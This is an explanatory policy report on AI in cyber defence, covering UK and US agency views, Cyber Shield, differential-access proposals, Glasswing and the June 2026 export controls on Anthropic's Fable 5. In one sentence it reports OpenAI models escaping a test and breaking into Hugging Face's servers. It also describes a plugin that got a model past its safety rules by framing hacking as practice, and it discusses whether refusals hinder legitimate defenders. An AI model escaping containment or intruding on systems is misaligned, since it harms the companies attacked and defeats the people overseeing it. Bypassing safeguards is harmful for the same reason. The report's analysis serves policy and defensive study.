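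GAO gives the fullest account of what hampers defenders who try to use AI. The experts it consulted named cost, a shortage of AI skills, the difficulty of fitting new tools into existing systems, poor data, privacy problems, inconsistent regulation and too little sharing of information. There are also no widely accepted criteria for judging how good a generative AI model is at attack or defence, so a hospital choosing between two products has to rely largely on what the sellers tell it.

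GAO sets out 16 policy options but does not present them as recommendations. Two are about the workforce, one to maintain people's existing security skills and the other to add expertise in AI. Seven are about governing the AI tools, for example by requiring a person to authorise consequential actions or by keeping a simpler system ready in case the AI fails. GAO's experts evidently worried about defenders trusting AI too much as well as having too little of it.

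### How defenders can use AI

The NCSC and AISI make the case for defensive AI in a joint blog post. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* describes three uses for it: making systems harder to attack, detecting and investigating threats, and automating the response. The agencies argue that organisations should build the foundations now to keep an advantage as models improve. The Five Eyes officials also urge defenders to use AI because attackers already do.

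The NCSC's Dave Chismon is more cautious. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) describes his argument that an attacker's AI gets a clear signal of success, because the exploit either works or doesn't, and that a failed attempt usually does the attacker little harm. A defender's AI often can't tell whether it has succeeded, and it acts on systems that people are using. A patch that takes down remote access, or a firewall rule that blocks a business function, can cause the disruption it was meant to prevent. A person therefore has to weigh each action and take responsibility for it.

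Chismon recommends starting with low-risk work, such as having AI summarise threat reports for human analysts. The NCSC suggests judging each task by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. A bad summary wastes an analyst's time, but an agent that wrongly disconnects a hospital's network could stop operations, and reconnecting it would not undo the harm. Chismon says agentic defence isn't ready to be relied on, and that organisations should keep improving their security in the traditional way.

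About six weeks later, the NCSC said in its annual review that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", because they own their systems and can monitor and change them. This can be reconciled with Chismon's view. Owners can search their code and fix it at their own pace before an attack, but they lose much of this advantage during one, when an automated response could do damage and a human one may be slow. If so, defenders would currently gain most from using AI to find and fix flaws in advance, as the government's hackathons did.

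### Cyber Shield

The UK's largest plan for defensive AI is Cyber Shield, which the NCSC described in detail on 7 July 2026. "Red" agents would look for weaknesses, and "blue" agents would defend networks against attacks in real time. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*, each organisation would control its own agents, which would share information securely with agents elsewhere. The plan also includes scanning critical internet addresses nationally and automatically blocking known malicious sites.

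Most of this doesn't exist yet. GCHQ's director, Anne Keast-Butler, said in May that the system should be operational within five years, according to Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure*. The NCSC acknowledges "significant delivery challenges". By November the government had allocated £60 million to a first phase, which will focus on detecting and blocking attacks. The NCSC will supply the platform and threat intelligence, while security companies and open-source developers build the agents. The government also plans a separate £70 million centre, NERV, which would use AI to find vulnerabilities across critical infrastructure and the wider economy.

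Project DROMOS, a search for flaws, is the part that has already run. It began as a four-week pilot, and the government then extended it to live systems, where it found hundreds of potential security problems, some of them critical. The project may overlap with the hackathons described earlier. The annual review's figures, as Martin reports them, don't show how many of the problems the government has fixed.

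Michael Jepson, who leads penetration testing at the security firm CybaVerse, told SecurityWeek that Cyber Shield was welcome but that most victims are still failing at the basics. He argued that many breaches come from bad processes and configurations, which an AI agent wouldn't flag. The hackathons are some evidence that an agent can flag bad processes, since one of the critical flaws found was in an automated process. But his broader point about the basics matches what the NCSC says about the attacks it sees.

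### CISA's access to Mythos

In the United States, even CISA, the agency responsible for civilian networks, had to wait for access to a leading model. On 10 June 2026, Kelley and DiMolfetta reported in *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* that technology leaders at federal agencies had no clear direction on how to obtain Anthropic's Mythos or use it on their networks. A day later, Kelley reported in *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* that officials had considered having CISA scan federal networks with the model.

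CISA may already have had the model by then. DiMolfetta reported on 17 June, in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*, that the agency had gained full access about a week earlier, still without clear White House guidance. That was roughly two months after Anthropic announced the model and about a week after Trump told CISA to help other defenders get security tools.

In early October Trump announced the administration's next project, a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, critical infrastructure operators and civil society groups. It did not include CISA, according to Geller (2026) in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*. CISA was still not part of it a month later, when experts told Geller, in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that the group could struggle to work with infrastructure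 operators without the agency. CISA kept its consulting role under the June order, so it still had some influence over AI policy, but the task force was taking on relationships that are a large part of CISA's job.

### What the documents cover, and penetration testers

The main documents give very different weight to the three needs:

| Document | Basic security and patching | Staff and money | Access to capable models |
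|---|---|---|---|
| NCSC assessment, May 2025 | Key to reducing the threat | Not discussed | Predicts unequal access but proposes no remedy |
| Five Eyes statement, June 2026 | All five practical actions | One line on authority and resources | Urges use of AI, but not who should get which models |
| GAO summary, November 2026 | One of 16 options is about applying the basics | Cost and skills are obstacles; two options on the workforce | No option to widen access; several would limit or check AI tools |
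| CISA guide, December 2026 | Most of the guide, alongside detection and response | Not discussed | Not discussed |

None of the four discusses what penetration testers need from AI models, or whether refusals hinder defenders. CISA's guide mentions penetration testing only in the title of an FBI warning about ARTEX, one of the attack frameworks. The NCSC's assessment mentions testing tools and model safeguards, but as things that skilled criminals would bypass to sell hacking services to less skilled ones.

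Other official comments also treat safeguards mainly as a barrier to attackers. In BCS's *Securing the age of AI*, an interview with GCHQ, the agency says the NCSC works with AISI on how robust safeguards are. According to Otto, the attackers in the attacks Italy described used a plugin that got the model past its safety rules by telling it to treat hacking tasks as practice exercises. Genuine testers might describe their work in similar words, so safeguards can have difficulty telling them from attackers.

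The closest thing to a comment on testers' work is a quotation in Expert Insights' article on the NCSC's view of frontier models: "We’re democratizing pentesting and red teaming." It refers to AI helping the government discover vulnerabilities that would have taken weeks or months to find, and is not a request for AI models to refuse testers less often. Anyone who argues that refusals hurt defenders will need evidence from other sources, though the agencies' silence doesn't show that refusals are harmless.

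### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* says the companies told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand future quantum computers.

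Three days earlier, the NSA had urged the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch to those standards, The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026). The US also briefed the UK's NCSC, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, and that it concerned algorithms now in use. Like the companies, the NCSC saw no immediate threat. Its March 2025 timetable had given organisations until 2035 to finish switching to post-quantum cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI now intend to complete their own switch in the first half of 2027.

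Withholding the methods gives defenders time but limits how they can use it. A weak algorithm may be built into thousands of products, so no single patch can fix it. Each organisation has to find where it uses the algorithm and replace it. Until somebody names the weak algorithms, a hospital can start listing its cryptography and asking suppliers about post-quantum versions, but it can't tell which systems to move first.

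## Should powerful cyber models be restricted or put in defenders' hands?

The agencies say little about which defenders should have the strongest models, so most of the arguments have come from AI companies, think tanks and individual officials. Almost all of them want defenders to have some advantage. They disagree about how many people can be given a model before attackers get access too, and about how long a restriction can keep attackers from getting an equivalent.

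### The arguments for restriction and for access

One argument for restriction is that a widely available model helps the least skilled attackers most. An experienced gang can already write malware and exploit a newly disclosed flaw. In its 2026 report *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, the Washington think tank CSIS expects AI to help less sophisticated attackers do the same. The NCSC found that attack tools had given a typical attacker no new capability by November 2026. That is evidence against this argument, though restrictions on the strongest models may partly explain the finding.

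The other argument for giving only trusted organisations the model at first is that they can use it to find and repair flaws in widely used software before attackers look for the same flaws. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) argues that AI finds flaws faster than people can fix them, and that developers can't simply rush out patches. A faulty update can itself cause disruption, as one from the security company CrowdStrike did at airports in 2024.

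Supporters of access argue that restrictions mainly constrain defenders, because attackers will get equivalent tools anyway. CSIS says that, by most assessments, China will match the leading American models in slightly less than a year, if it hasn't already. Cory Ondrejka, the chief technology officer of the military software company Onebrief, adds that attackers can use stolen accounts, leaked models or foreign software, while American defenders have to go through procurement and audits.

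*The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It* (Ondrejka, 2026) provides the best evidence that safeguards can hinder defenders. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. To analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, Hugging Face's security team had to give an AI model the intruder's commands and exploit code. The safeguards on commercial models blocked this work, so the team switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that it ran on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

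This is only one case, and Hugging Face was unusually well placed to switch models. A hospital with two IT staff probably couldn't have switched. Ondrejka concedes that the safeguards exist for a good reason, and that giving verified defenders fuller access creates a new risk, because an intruder can steal their credentials.

Several of these authors have an interest in the outcome. Ondrejka says Onebrief has a commercial interest in the access rules he proposes. Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, funded the CSIS report, and Google sells frontier models. Shaun Ee is a consultant on AI policy and cybersecurity, and he and Jam Kraprayoon have a professional stake in "differential access", a term they say they coined.

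### Differential access

Differential access is a policy of giving defenders earlier or fuller use of a cyber capability than potential attackers get. The term comes from a May 2025 paper by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), where Kraprayoon works and Ee used to work. The paper is mainly advice to developers and sets out three approaches. IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* summarises them for governments.

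| Approach | Suited to | Who gets the capability | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote Access | Lower-risk capabilities | Anyone, with extra help for important defenders | Little oversight of misuse |
| Manage Access | Medium-risk capabilities | Vetted users, with more for the most trusted | Complicated to run, and may favour large organisations |
| Deny by Default | The highest-risk capabilities, such as those of a state's hackers | A few selected defenders | Leaves other defenders unprepared if attackers get an equivalent |

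A developer first measures what the model can do, on a scale from 0 to 6. Levels 1 to 4 match AISI's tiers, from technical non-expert to expert, and levels 5 and 6 represent the skills of moderately resourced and well-resourced states. The model's highest score in any area sets its level, so a model that scores 2 at one skill and 5 at another should be treated as a 5. The higher the level, the fewer people should have the model. Safeguards that reliably remove a capability can justify a wider release.

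The developer then decides what it wants to achieve, such as fixing flaws in open-source software, and assesses the defenders who could help. The paper gives two criteria for this assessment. Maturity is how securely an organisation can handle the model and whether it has the staff to use it. Criticality is how much everyone else depends on the organisation.

Companies such as Microsoft and agencies such as the NCSC are both critical and mature, so they get access first. Many electricity and water companies are critical but not mature. They are also a priority, but the paper suggests reaching them through the security firms and equipment makers that already serve them. Independent researchers are often mature but less critical, so they get access later and would be among the first to lose it if a model's abilities rose sharply.

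These are guidelines, with no fixed score for moving from one approach to the next. Two developers could therefore both follow the paper and release similar models to very different groups.

### Illustration: a small penetration-testing firm

Suppose a hospital hires a three-person firm to test its booking system. The firm suspects a flaw in the login page and wants an AI model to write an exploit that would prove it.

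Under Promote Access, the firm opens an account or downloads the model and gets its exploit the same day. A criminal can do this too, so the approach makes sense only if the model adds little to what attackers already have.

Under Manage Access, the firm has to prove who it is and show a record of legitimate work. The paper's sample tiers would probably let it write an exploit that demonstrates a flaw, but not get a detailed plan for attacking a named target. This is awkward for penetration testers, whose clients pay them to attack a named target. The developer would also monitor the firm's use. A firm without security certificates or outside audits might fail the vetting, or pass it only after the hospital's contract had ended.

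Under Deny by Default, the firm gets no access to the model. The paper suggests that a government or developer could instead run the model and test other organisations' systems as a service. If the hospital were on the list of organisations to be tested, it might get a better test than the firm could offer, and the firm would lose the job. Otherwise, the firm would have to write the exploit by hand or use a weaker open-weight model.

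### Glasswing and Trusted Access for Cyber

Anthropic and OpenAI have each tried a version of Manage Access. In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave a small group of organisations access to its Mythos model to find and fix flaws in widely used software. In a 2026 IAPS memo, *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt count 12 major technology firms among the launch partners, including Apple, Cisco and Microsoft.

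OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber is broader. It offers models tuned for security work, such as GPT-5.4-Cyber, to vetted companies and individual researchers, and gives more capability to those who qualify for a higher tier. The three-person firm above might get into OpenAI's programme but would have had little chance of joining Glasswing at its launch.

The main objection to both programmes is that they leave out the defenders who most need help. Ee and Kraprayoon point out that Glasswing's first members were mostly large American firms, while hospitals, utilities and port authorities have old systems and can't compete for security staff. Defenders outside the United States also run systems that the rest of the world relies on. OpenAI has proposed extending its programme to allied democracies over time.

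Many of these organisations would need more than an invitation. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt estimate that Mythos costs about 25 times as much to run as smaller models. Both companies offer usage grants, but a hospital would still need staff to use them.

IAPS argues that governments should do what the companies can't. Its memo recommends that the US government negotiate access for federal agencies, contractors and infrastructure operators, including access to cheaper models. It also suggests that CISA and the NSA try automated penetration testing on federal networks, which CISA could later offer to states and utilities. Ee and Kraprayoon propose that governments fund engineers to work inside under-resourced organisations. They cite a US health research programme that is spending more than $40 million on tools to find and patch security flaws in hospitals. One team is building simulated hospitals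 to test the tools.

CSIS wants Congress to fund security work for small businesses, open-source projects and local utilities, and wants technology companies to release some of their defensive tools openly. It also supports the 30-day review in Trump's June order, but would make this voluntary review mandatory for any new frontier model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. CSIS says the government shouldn't keep flaws it finds during a review secret so it can use them for spying, because China could find the same flaws within months.

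These proposals help small American defenders more than foreign ones. Ee and Kraprayoon say the effort must extend beyond national borders, but the IAPS memo and the CSIS report are both plans for the United States. Days after *Beyond Glasswing* appeared, the US government cut off foreign defenders' access altogether.

### The export controls of June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and gave a small number of Glasswing partners Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Agencies within the Commerce Department had tested Fable and approved its launch, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*.

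Amazon researchers then reported a way around Fable's safeguards. Amazon has invested $13 billion in Anthropic, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed the matter with US officials. People familiar with the talks told the newspaper that he raised concerns about frontier models in general rather than Anthropic in particular.

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone, including American defenders.

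#### The government's reasons

Officials gave more than one reason for the restriction. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the bypass made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A source close to Anthropic denied to Axios that the company had refused to fix the problem. An unnamed official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within weeks (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*).

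The right remedy depends on the reason for the controls. If Fable's safeguards were faulty, Anthropic could fix them and the controls could end. If the government needed time to secure its systems, fixing one product would not have been enough, because rival models had comparable abilities. The government placed no such controls on OpenAI's models.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress in July that the department had acted on its own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, not on a phone call. He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the decision and said no such review was required (S&P Global, 2026).

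#### Anthropic's reply and outside criticism

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the bypass was narrow and had revealed only minor flaws that were already known. Anthropic argues that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases. It accepts that government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

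Anthropic's technical argument is fairly strong, although the company had an obvious interest in getting its product back on sale and was preparing to list its shares. It later tested several less capable models, including a Chinese one, and found they could identify the same flaws. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that dozens of security practitioners also called the controls misguided.

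The European Commission, which had recently gained access to Anthropic's latest models, objected to the order's distinction between Americans and everyone else. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said on 14 June that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). The Commission also took the episode as a reason for Europe to depend less on foreign technology, a policy it already favoured.

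Helen Toner, who directs a security research centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board, told the Financial Times that export control was "very poorly suited" to the government's aim. She said nobody can fully prevent people from bypassing safeguards, and that the order kept the model from allies just when they were supposed to be using it for defence.

Toner's criticism is persuasive. The differential access paper proposes choosing users by how well they can protect a model and how many people depend on them. An order based on nationality would, on its face, let an American criminal keep using Fable while cutting off a British or French cyber agency.

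The legal basis was also shaky. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, Commerce restricted people from every country by citing a rule about military intelligence users from a set list of countries, such as Russia and China. Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks the government had a plausible legal framework but doubts that using a model remotely counts as an export.

#### The terms of release

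On 26 June, Lutnick allowed more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, including their foreign employees, to use Mythos 5 again. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that his letter referred to "certain trusted partners" and cited a promise by Anthropic to work with the government on standards and releases. The government lifted the remaining controls on Fable on 30 June, and the public could use it again the next day.

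In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says it agreed to give the government early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It also agreed to report serious safeguard bypasses quickly, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and take part in the vulnerability clearinghouse that Trump ordered. Anthropic also began work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for how serious a bypass is, based on what it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find.

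Some of the burden fell on defenders. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Foreign Glasswing partners were still waiting for Mythos 5 when the controls ended. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit a model's spread if they didn't follow the voluntary process in Trump's order.

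### How much time does restriction buy?

The 18 days of export controls gave defenders very little extra time, even if they worked perfectly against foreign attackers. A longer restriction could give defenders more, but it becomes less useful once an open-weight model can do the same things. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched a closed model from February on short cyber tasks and one from the previous November on simulated networks. The lag was four to seven months, down from six to ten in AISI's earlier tests.

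If the length of task that the best models can complete keeps doubling every 4.7 months (AISI's February estimate), a four-month lag means that the best closed model can complete tasks about 1.8 times as long (2^(4/4.7)) as the best open-weight model can, and a seven-month lag means about 2.8 times as long (2^(7/4.7)). This is a real disadvantage for attackers who rely on open-weight models, but a temporary one, because they may well have the equal of a restricted model by the time defenders have had it for seven months.

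Open-weight models also have advantages for an attacker. They are much cheaper to run, and their safeguards are easy to bypass, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. And their developers cannot close an attacker's account.

Developers can try to leave dangerous skills out of an open-weight model, for example by keeping cyberattack material out of its training data. This probably has a limited effect, because much of a model's hacking ability comes from its skill at programming, which no developer wants to remove.

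The delay gained by restricting a model helps organisations that patch quickly the most. Suppose a software maker uses a restricted model to find a flaw and publishes a patch two months later, and attackers get an equivalent model after six months. A cloud company that installs the patch overnight is safe four months before attackers get the model. A hospital that takes eight months to install it stays exposed until month ten. Restriction only delays the danger to the hospital, and attackers can also study the patch from month two.

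Ee and Kraprayoon compare restricting powerful cyber models to China's Covid-19 policy, which kept infections low for two years but left many elderly people without effective protection when it ended. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt note that hospitals and utilities have to keep their systems running all day, and that installing every patch is disruptive and often unnecessary. They propose AI tools that would identify the most important flaws and suggest ways to protect systems that can't be patched. A cheaper model may be good enough for this.
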